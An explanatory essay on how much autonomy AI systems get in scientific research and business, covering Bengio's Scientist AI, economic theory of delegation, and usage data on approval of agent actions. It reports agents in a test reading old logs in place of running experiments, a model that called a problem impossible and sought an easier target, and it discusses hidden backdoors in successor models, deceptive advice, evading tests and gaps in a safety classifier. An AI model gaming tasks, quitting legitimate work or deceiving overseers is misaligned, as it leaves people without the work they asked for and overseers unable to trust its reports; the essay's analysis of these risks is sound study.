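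The system chooses experiments to propose by their information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose the team thinks a poor electrolyte is equally likely to be caused by ions getting stuck inside the crystals or at the boundaries between them. A measurement that would come out the same either way gains 0 bits. One that always identifies the right explanation gains 1 bit, and one that does so only 90% of the time gains 0.53 bits.

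There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so Bengio and colleagues would train a further network to propose experiments, with more informative ones proposed more often. The network would learn from imagined results, which the system would generate by picking a candidate experiment, drawing a theory from its current distribution and predicting what would happen if that theory were true. People would then run the chosen experiment in reality or in simulation, and the new data would start the next round.

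LawZero is still building the system, so nobody knows how good its experiments would be.

### Is choosing an experiment already pursuing a goal?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, argues that science works best when the AI actively seeks out information, which is agentic behavior. If so, a developer that forbids this will always trail developers that allow it. The essay also argues that when two things occur together, either may cause the other or something else may cause both, and no amount of data will show which without causal assumptions or interventions.

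The argument about causes is sound, but it shows only that somebody has to intervene. In the Scientist AI's cycle, the system proposes the intervention and a technician carries it out. A commenter also noted that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede their effects. The essay's author replied that an AI relying on what people had written about causes would be an index of knowledge, not a scientist. That objection would be fair to an AI that never received new experimental data, but the Scientist AI is designed to receive it.

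The charge that the system has a goal is harder to dismiss. Ranking experiments by information gain is a form of preference, and it might favor improper ways of gaining information. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained to maximize its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

They reply that the danger comes from rewarding effects in the real world. A reinforcement learning agent can earn more reward by changing its surroundings, whereas training the Scientist AI only adjusts its parameters to fit a fixed dataset. The system also keeps no memory between questions. Its operators can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it gains nothing from self-fulfilling predictions. When it designs experiments, they can rule out any that tamper with the source of the data or with the AI's own code.

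This reply is good for a single question but weaker for a long research program, in which every result goes back into the system and shapes the next proposal, much as it would in an agent. The difference is that between rounds, people decide what to run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans of action could bring back dangerous sub-goals, and that unintended agency needs more research.

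Informative experiments can be harmful, such as altering a virus to learn which mutations make it more contagious. The proposal has a second Scientist AI vet the experiments. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that it is unclear why the second system is needed if the first is trustworthy. But an honest system could correctly report that the virus experiment would be very informative, and the experiment would still need a separate safety check.

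Someone who wants full autonomy can still use such a predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which an external program, the scaffold, is given the goal, makes plans and proposes actions, while the predictor only estimates their consequences. This system is an autonomous agent if no person approves the actions, but the goal-seeking happens in the scaffold rather than in the predictor.

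### What people did in five cases

Recent AI results in science differ a great deal in how much people did.

| Result | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicted the shapes of proteins | Chose the proteins and used the predictions in their own research |
| Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Found the disproof | Posed the problem long before |
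| Attack on HAWK | Found, developed and tested the attack | Chose the target and managed the project |
| CRISPR-like system | Searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences | Ran laboratory tests, and guided the search to a disputed extent |
| GPT-6 protein design | Designed the shapes of small proteins | Tested the designs in a laboratory |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the clearest success for a bounded system. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence and does nothing else, and more than 3 million researchers have used it, according to daily.dev. Kohli (2026) describes AI as science's newest instrument in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. But in May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, where Kohli works, signaled a shift from specialized tools toward systems that could conduct research autonomously.

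Mathematics requires no laboratory, so an AI can carry out the whole research cycle by itself. In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. It constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

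This is a success for AI that works on its own, but it is weaker evidence that research needs agents that can act directly on the world. A model can spend weeks searching for a proof on an isolated computer and then produce a document. The document has no significant effects until people decide what to do with it, so such a model is still a bounded system.

The attack on HAWK shows how little expert help such work can require. HAWK is an experimental digital signature system. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of an attack from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor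 of about 67 million. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave mostly managerial advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

In a companion project, Claude improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The human contribution was mostly persistence. Claude at first declared the problem impossible and later tried to switch to an easier cipher, and a researcher told it to keep looking for something worth publishing. Claude took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. By Amdahl's law, an AI that found the attack instantly would have made the project only about 1.25 times faster. The researchers were not cryptographers, so experts might have verified the attack faster.

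### How much did people guide the 950 agents?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had discovered an unusual genetic system in viruses after 21 hours of searching. The agents noticed a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, which Anthropic compared to the pattern that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that scientists then tested the system in the laboratory. Its function was still unknown in early October.

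Biologists disputed how much of a discovery this was. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports a widely shared objection that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. On that view, the agents formed a hypothesis and left the harder work to people.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, whose Copenhagen team had studied the same structures, had discussed his team's unpublished work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied it. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

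If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case is closer to a very fast database search than to autonomous research. Even by Anthropic's account, people set up the laboratory and ran the experiments. The agents' advantage was probably scale, since few teams could assign 950 people to read genetic sequences for a day.

### Agents that operate specialized tools

Protein design shows what autonomy adds when good narrow tools already exist. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and specialized models then supplied their amino acid sequences and selected which to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs, or 10.9%, attached to their targets in the laboratory. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%, but from a different experiment, so the comparison is rough. In a computer test of how well designs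 matched a required structure, an internal OpenAI model scored 43.7% and RFdiffusion 27.8%.

General models may therefore soon replace some specialized ones. For now, agents save more time by operating the specialized models than by replacing them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that using these tools generally takes computational experts days or weeks. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that in Anthropic's tests, a Claude model working alone matched or beat skilled operators at choosing where a protein should attach, running the design software and recovering from failures. Anthropic said this sped up parts of drug design about tenfold.

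In this arrangement, an agent runs the narrow tool in place of a human operator. Requiring an expert to run each program by hand clearly gives up the benefit of that automation. People could still decide what the laboratory makes, however, since an agent could run the software unattended and then give a chemist twenty designs to choose from.

### Can AI do the whole cycle?

The British research agency ARIA tested whether AI can discover rules it could not have read about. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built virtual worlds for five fields, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. Their system proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and ran them on simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. They counted each model's best run out of three.

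GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world built to test causal reasoning, Gemini found every causal relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three laws in physics, ecology or genetics. The test did not subtract points for false laws, so a model that found three laws and invented two scored the same as one that reported only those three. Scores had risen sharply over the preceding six months, and newer models would presumably do better.

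The agents also sometimes tried to read logs of earlier attempts instead of doing experiments, until the researchers blocked their access. Rowstron and Chadha attribute this shortcut to a fault in the test setup, since old logs are useful evidence. It is also a mild form of what worries Bengio and colleagues, because the agents pursued the stated goal in a way that defeated its purpose.

Bisht and colleagues doubt that today's agents can make discoveries autonomously in the natural sciences. They expect AI to choose questions about properties that are easy to measure, such as conductivity, over harder questions, such as whether a battery can be recycled. They also found that 12 leading models gave similar answers when asked for hypotheses, which suggests that a laboratory running a thousand agents may not get a thousand independent ideas. They do not extend their doubts to mathematics, where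 software can check a proof in seconds.

They also argue that journals rarely publish failures, so an AI trained on papers won't know which recipes several laboratories have tried and abandoned. An AI could discover these failures by running its own experiments, which could be an argument for more autonomy, but it could also learn about them if people wrote them down. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses, without running any experiments of its own, predicted successful reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did.

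Scientists still tend to supply the research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. The academics often asked the AI for broad directions to explore, but they typically brought their own specific research questions and asked the AI to refine or evaluate them. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. Its main finding, as summarized in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they consider hardest.

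### The laboratory as the slow step

As AI speeds up scientists' thinking, more of their ideas are left waiting to be tested. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results. The survey relies on scientists' own reports rather than measured output, but the long time needed to check the AES attack is consistent with that conclusion.

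The case for autonomy is weaker where experiments are slow. If making a new electrolyte takes three months, waiting a day for a chemist to approve it adds about 1% to the total time. If the experiment is a three-hour simulation, the same wait makes it take nine times as long. Human approval therefore slows much of today's chemistry and biology very little, but it will slow them a lot if robots make laboratory work fast.

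Codreanu and colleagues also found that general chatbots and specialized models complement each other. Scientists use chatbots for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized models for predictions in their own field. A laboratory can already combine the two without authorizing either to run an experiment.

### AI research itself

The pull toward autonomy is strongest in AI research, because the experiments run on computers. An agent can think of a change to a training method, write the code, run the test and read the score. Developers also use the results themselves, since a better model can help build the next one. In Sytsma's RAND model, much of the rapid growth comes from agents that add to the research workforce in this way.

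Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), which cites a securities filing. In the third quarter, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

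The 26% figure matters more to this dispute, but it is less certain. It comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude did the work under human supervision. Writing 45 times as much code does not mean making 45 times as much progress, but someone who read all of a colleague's code in 2024 would now have 45 times as much to read. Anthropic's engineers presumably read the code less closely or rely on AI to do some of the checking.

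Bengio and colleagues think untrusted agents are most dangerous in AI research. An agent with hidden goals could help design its successor and put an unnoticed back door in the code. They would use the Scientist AI for this research instead, because people could trust its proposals. But the Scientist AI is not yet fully built, while Claude's share of the work at Anthropic went from negligible to a quarter in six months. A developer that waited for the safer system would go without that help until then.

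Engineers could stay involved and slow the research less by approving experiments in batches, so that one decision covers 200 training runs and a fixed amount of computing. This gives the AI more autonomy than approving runs one by one, and a bad idea can waste the whole batch. But large training experiments often have to wait for processors, and if a person reviews the next batch while the current one is running, the review adds no delay.

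## When does it pay to delegate authority to an AI?

An engineer who approves 200 training runs at once leaves most of the individual choices to the AI that proposed them. Managers have long had to decide how much to delegate to employees, who often know more than the manager but may have different aims. Economists modeled this problem well before AI agents existed, and some now apply those models to AI.

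### Who really decides?

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as an employee, both look for a good project. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts on another's behalf, with or without autonomy.) The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. The principal gets *B* from the project that is best for them, but on average only a share α of *B* from the agent's favorite.

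A principal who keeps authority chooses the best project when informed and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal. If the principal delegates, the agent chooses its own favorite when informed and otherwise follows the principal's suggestion. Before any cost of gathering information, the principal receives

Keeping authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Delegating: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Suppose a travel manager supervises a booking AI. The best plan for a trip is worth $100 to the company, and the AI's favorite is worth $80 on average. The manager has a 30% chance of knowing the options well enough to choose, and the AI has a 90% chance. The company gets $80.40 on average if the manager keeps authority and $75 if the manager delegates it.

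Now suppose that staying informed costs the manager $10 of working time per trip. A manager who keeps authority and checks the proposals then receives $70.40. One who stops checking receives 0.9 × $80 = $72, whether or not they keep the right to overrule the AI, so the best course is to approve every proposal unread. A manager who does this keeps formal authority but has no real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model this is a rational response to a well-informed agent, but we would need usage data to know how often people behave this way.

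Checking is worth E(1 − eα)B, or $8.40 in this example. If the AI improves so that *e* is 0.99 and α is 0.95, checking is worth only about $1.80. But these figures hold only if a bad proposal does nothing worse than waste an opportunity. An α of 0.8 could mean that 80% of proposals are ideal and 20% are worthless. If each of those 20% instead lost the company $100, α would fall to 0.6 and checking would be worth $13.80, more than it costs.

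Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole show that managers learn less about each subordinate's work when they have more subordinates, and investigate less when they have less time before a deadline. AI agents can add to both pressures by making many proposals quickly. Economist Joshua Gans's slides for the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) used the phrase "real machine authority" and considered how human judgment might worsen as one person oversees more situations. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options a manager sees. For example, a clerk may pick one of three hotels after the software has already rejected two hundred others.

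Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action at a cost. This resembles having a human on the loop. If canceling a hotel costs $40, the manager will cancel only when another hotel would be more than $40 better.

### Why give up the right to decide?

If the manager and the AI each put in the same effort whether or not the manager delegates, keeping authority is better than delegating by eE(1 − α)B, which cannot be negative. In the first example, both are informed 27% of the time, and being able to overrule the AI is then worth $20 on average, which accounts for the $5.40 difference.

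Aghion and Tirole argue for delegation mainly because it makes the agent work harder. An employee who expects the manager to overrule them has less reason to research a project. Suppose an employee finds a good plan 60% of the time when the manager has the final say, but 70% of the time when the decision is their own. With the other numbers unchanged, keeping authority yields $63.60 and delegating yields $65. A second reason to delegate is that people value control over their work, so they may accept lower pay for it.

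Neither reason applies well to AI. A booking system can search as many flights as its instructions and computing budget allow, whoever has the final say, and it doesn't need higher pay if a clerk keeps rejecting its suggestions. The remaining advantage of delegating is that it saves the cost of approval. If approving a proposal unread costs $3 in wages and delay, the rubber-stamping manager gets $69 per trip, while one who delegates gets $72. That favors autonomy, but by much less than comparing careful review with no review would suggest.

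Delegation to an AI can also be easier to reverse than delegation under the contracts Aghion and Tirole considered, which give an employee an irrevocable right to decide. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends their theory to a company that keeps adjusting an AI's authority as it learns how well the AI performs. For example, a company could let the AI book trips under $500 without approval for a month, then raise or lower the limit depending on how well it performed.

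In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) apply the effort problem to the human. In their model, a company has an AI that finds its best project with probability *E* at no extra cost, and must decide whether the AI or an employee gets the final say. The employee puts in less effort as the AI improves, and less still if the AI has the final say. They describe this as the danger that people will "fall asleep at the wheel."

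The table applies their formulas to an employee whose effort responds strongly to the AI. The best project pays the company $100, and the employee's favorite pays it $90. The AI's choice gives the employee half the personal benefit their favorite would.

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Company's payoff if the employee has the final say | Company's payoff if the AI has the final say |
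|---|---|---|
| No AI | $90 | n/a |
| 30% | $81 | $74 |
| 60% | $81 | $74 |
| 95% | $92 | $95 |

When the AI succeeds 60% of the time, an employee with the final say finds a good project 70% of the time, while an employee without it finds one only 40% of the time. A mediocre AI therefore leaves the company worse off than no AI. The company benefits from giving the AI the final say only once the AI succeeds about 88% of the time.

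Athey and colleagues conclude that a company might prefer an AI that is less reliable, or whose choices its employees dislike, because it keeps the employees alert. Their model leaves out paying employees for results, which might achieve the same thing more cheaply. Their argument is a reason to keep people in charge of imperfect AI, but that reason disappears as the AI becomes reliable.

### Advice from a biased expert

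In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal can see which project is best, but a user who asks an AI for advice often has no way to find out. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much an uninformed person can learn from an expert whose aims differ from their own.

Suppose the right amount to spend on a trip is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the adviser knows it. The company wants to spend exactly that amount. The adviser, which earns a commission, wants the company to spend $120 more than that. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount it prefers.

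If the company believed every figure, the adviser would add $120. If the company subtracted $120 to correct for this, the adviser would add $240, and so on. An exact figure is therefore not credible. The adviser can credibly say only whether the right amount is below or above $260, and the company then spends the midpoint of that range, $130 or $630. The boundary is at $260 because an adviser who knows $260 is right would prefer $380, which is equally far from both midpoints. At any other boundary, the adviser would sometimes gain by naming the wrong range.

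The company could instead let the adviser spend the money, and would then overspend by $120 every time.

| Arrangement | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the adviser and always spend $500 | $289 |
| Ask for advice | $188 |
| Delegate | $120 |
| Delegate with a limit of $880 | $110 |
| Delegate with a limit of $500 | $218 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating a decision is better for the principal than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In this example, delegation is better until the adviser's bias reaches about $289, above which the company should ignore the adviser. Asking a biased system only for advice is therefore not necessarily safer, because a principal who insists on deciding loses information that the adviser would have used.

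A spending limit can improve on full delegation. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) explains that a tight limit rules out choices the principal would have welcomed, while a loose one lets the agent act on its bias. A limit of $880 stops some of the overspending on expensive trips, but a limit of $500 makes the typical error worse than having no limit.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. This differs from the earlier result that the right to overrule never hurts when effort is fixed, because Dessein's agent anticipates the veto and can shape its proposals to avoid one. The principal then learns less from the proposals about what the agent knows. Human approval of an AI's plans has the same drawback only if the AI adapts its plans to get them past the reviewer.

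*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave like Crawford and Sobel's adviser. It gave eight models the true figure, a bias and the payoff rule, and asked each to send a message. The models mostly reported the true figure plus their bias. On the scale of the travel example, with a $10 bias, 99.5% of the reports were within $2 of the true figure plus $10. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

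A company that knew the bias could subtract it and spend almost exactly the right amount, so advice would beat delegation. It could estimate the bias from past trips if it later learned what they should have cost. But the models were capable of strategic vagueness. When the prompt included the number of ranges that theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. Training a model to earn commissions might lead it to be vague without that prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

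### Where the employee analogy fails

A manager may know roughly how an employee's interests differ from the company's, but may not know even the direction of an AI's bias. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1 and treating one who doesn't is worth −1, so without further information a hospital should treat nobody. A trait divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the hospital asks an AI how that trait relates to who needs treatment.

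In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with the hospital's records. The hospital treats the larger group, helps nobody and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, the hospital should use the AI only if it was more than 60% sure that the AI was aligned.

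This AI only advises the hospital, which makes every decision. Limiting a system to advice therefore offers little protection if people follow the advice and cannot check it. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI can influence, although this also limits how much it can help. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives only a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% of patients to get the wrong treatment.

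Delegating to an AI can remain risky even as the AI becomes more capable. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that delegating to a better-informed agent can leave a principal worse off, because a biased agent can use its information against the principal's interests. The agent's extra knowledge never hurts a principal who chooses correctly whether to delegate, but choosing correctly requires knowing the agent's bias.

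Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, a company should expect about ten dishonest ones. If one model has a 1% chance of being badly misaligned and the company runs 1,000 copies, there is a 99% chance that none are misaligned and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number is ten in both cases, but a company that could survive ten dishonest employees might not survive 1,000 misaligned agents.

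For the same reason, a second copy of the same AI gives a poor second opinion. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) explains how a decision-maker can sometimes get the truth from two biased experts by responding to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. Two copies with the same bias might exaggerate by the same amount, agree, and so avoid that action. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several AI systems with different goals. A company could buy advice from rival developers, though this helps less if their models learned from similar data.

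Companies also influence employees through pay, reputation and the threat of dismissal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough bonus for profitable projects makes the agent always recommend what is best for the principal. An AI has no use for a bonus, and the nearest equivalent is reward during training, which the developer usually controls, not the company using the model. *Behavioural feasible set* points out that the older theories assume an organization can revise its decision boundaries through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. A travel company can still restrict what its booking system may do. It can also threaten to switch suppliers, which may discipline the developer even if it has no effect on the model.

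Good presentation is also weaker evidence of good work when it comes from an AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI can easily imitate signals of quality that take people a lot of effort to produce. An employee who submits a detailed 40-page report has probably spent days on the subject, but an AI can write one in minutes without checking the facts. Such differences make supervision more expensive, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that for high-stakes tasks, careful monitoring may make an AI cost more than a human delegate.

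In one respect, though, an AI is easier to supervise than an employee, because a company can test it thousands of times and erase its memory of each test. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 theoretical model by Chen and colleagues in which the AI cannot tell tests from real tasks. With enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection, and the company does as well as if it had known the AI's alignment from the start. The result depends on the tests being indistinguishable from real work, and it is much easier to create a realistic test of booking a hotel than of deciding whether to move the company's entire savings.

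## How much autonomy do users and firms grant today?

Economic theory can explain why a manager might approve an AI's proposals without reading them, but measuring how often people do this requires usage data. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to classify large samples of its users' sessions. The samples cover only Anthropic's customers, and the results depend on how well Claude classifies the sessions.

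### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user also sends corrections as needed. The other three count as augmentation. A traveler who asks how Lisbon's transit passes work is learning, one who goes through several drafts of an itinerary with Claude is iterating on a task, and one who asks Claude to check a finished itinerary is validating it.

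These labels describe how much of the work people hand over, which is only loosely related to autonomy. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. The user also decides what to do with the translation, so Claude is still a bounded system.

The Index tracks use of Claude through the chat product, Claude.ai, and through the programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to Claude.

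| Month of sample | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Interface: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | n/a |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | n/a | sharply lower |

Directive conversations, in which users delegate tasks to Claude, rose from 27% of chats in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to collaborate with Claude. It had also switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, though it says such switches usually have modest effects. Automation in November was still 4 percentage points above its January level, so any upward trend in chat is slow.

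Automation has been much more common on the programming interface, as one would expect, since software that submits ten thousand invoices for Claude to read doesn't need a back-and-forth conversation. But each record in the interface data is a single request and its response, separated from any longer exchange, so a request can look fully automated even if a clerk checks the result an hour later.

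### Why did automation on the interface fall?

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation on the interface had "decreased sharply" since November, but did not explain why. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributed the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, but a change in the traffic itself is a more likely cause.

The interface sample includes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which produced a large share of the traffic by February. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, so if a programmer steers it through a long repair, the sample may include dozens of requests that look collaborative.

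Suppose that 45% of Claude Code requests and 75% of all other requests are automated. If Claude Code grows from none of the sample to 40% of it, the overall automation rate falls from 75% to 63%, even though no customer has changed how they work. These figures are invented, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. But the fall in the overall rate is poor evidence that companies took work back from AI. Over the same three months, two kinds of largely unattended work at least doubled their share of the interface's traffic: sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and automated trading and market monitoring.

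### The same task in two products

In June 2026 Anthropic compared its products by having Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much each session left for the AI to decide. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) on 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average. About a third of this gap arose because people use Claude Code for different kinds of work, and the rest because they delegated more to it when doing the same kind of work. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

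More capable models explain only part of the difference. Claude Code sessions run on Anthropic's Opus models far more often, but among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Product design therefore seems to affect how much autonomy people grant, though people who choose a programming agent may already be more willing to delegate.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and about 16 in sessions where Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

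A prompt from someone who knew the subject well typically led to twelve actions, compared with five for a novice's prompt, probably because experts gave more precise instructions. Anthropic could verify success, for example because the code passed its tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. The user's knowledge evidently still mattered when Claude carried out the work. But the study excluded sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and are presumably where people decide least.

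### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

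Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between a prompt and the next stop. Users can interrupt more often even as they approve fewer individual steps, because interruption replaces approval as their way of supervising Claude. A user who approves every step can refuse the next one and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who lets Claude run has no other way to stop it.

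Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They still let 91% of turns run without interrupting.

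Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This safeguard works only if the agent recognizes when it should ask.

In chat, experience had the opposite effect. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions than newer users and iterated more. It had previously guessed that experienced users would automate more. People may be learning which kinds of involvement improve the result, which would explain both findings. For example, discussing a draft usually improves it, while approving Claude's request to list the files in a folder does not improve the result.

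### How many actions have a person behind them?

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls on its interface, each a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

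The 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. "In some way" is also a weak standard, since it does not require a person to have approved the action. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls for the most complex ones, where errors are probably hardest to spot. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. However, a person may review an agent's finished work in a customer's own software, where Anthropic cannot see it.

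Only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, but if they were spread evenly, a job with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are surely concentrated in certain jobs, so reviewing only the irreversible actions would slow work only slightly, provided a company can identify them in advance.

### Approval fatigue

When people are asked for approval often, they stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action. This rate alone does not show carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no.

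Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

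The company gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught to 89.6%, which shows almost no complementarity.

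The testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

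Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behavior and that auto mode is an improvement, but he wants independent verification of Anthropic's broader security claims. He notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also doubts that any such check could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package if the agent's instructions present the installation as a routine step in testing. He would rather limit agents' affordances by denying them access to data or tools that could cause harm.

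Many users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 62% had at least once told Claude Code to stop asking about commands or had switched off its permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans, and in October it announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. The February rates of automatic approval therefore come from a time when people had to opt out of supervision, whereas most users now have to opt in to it.

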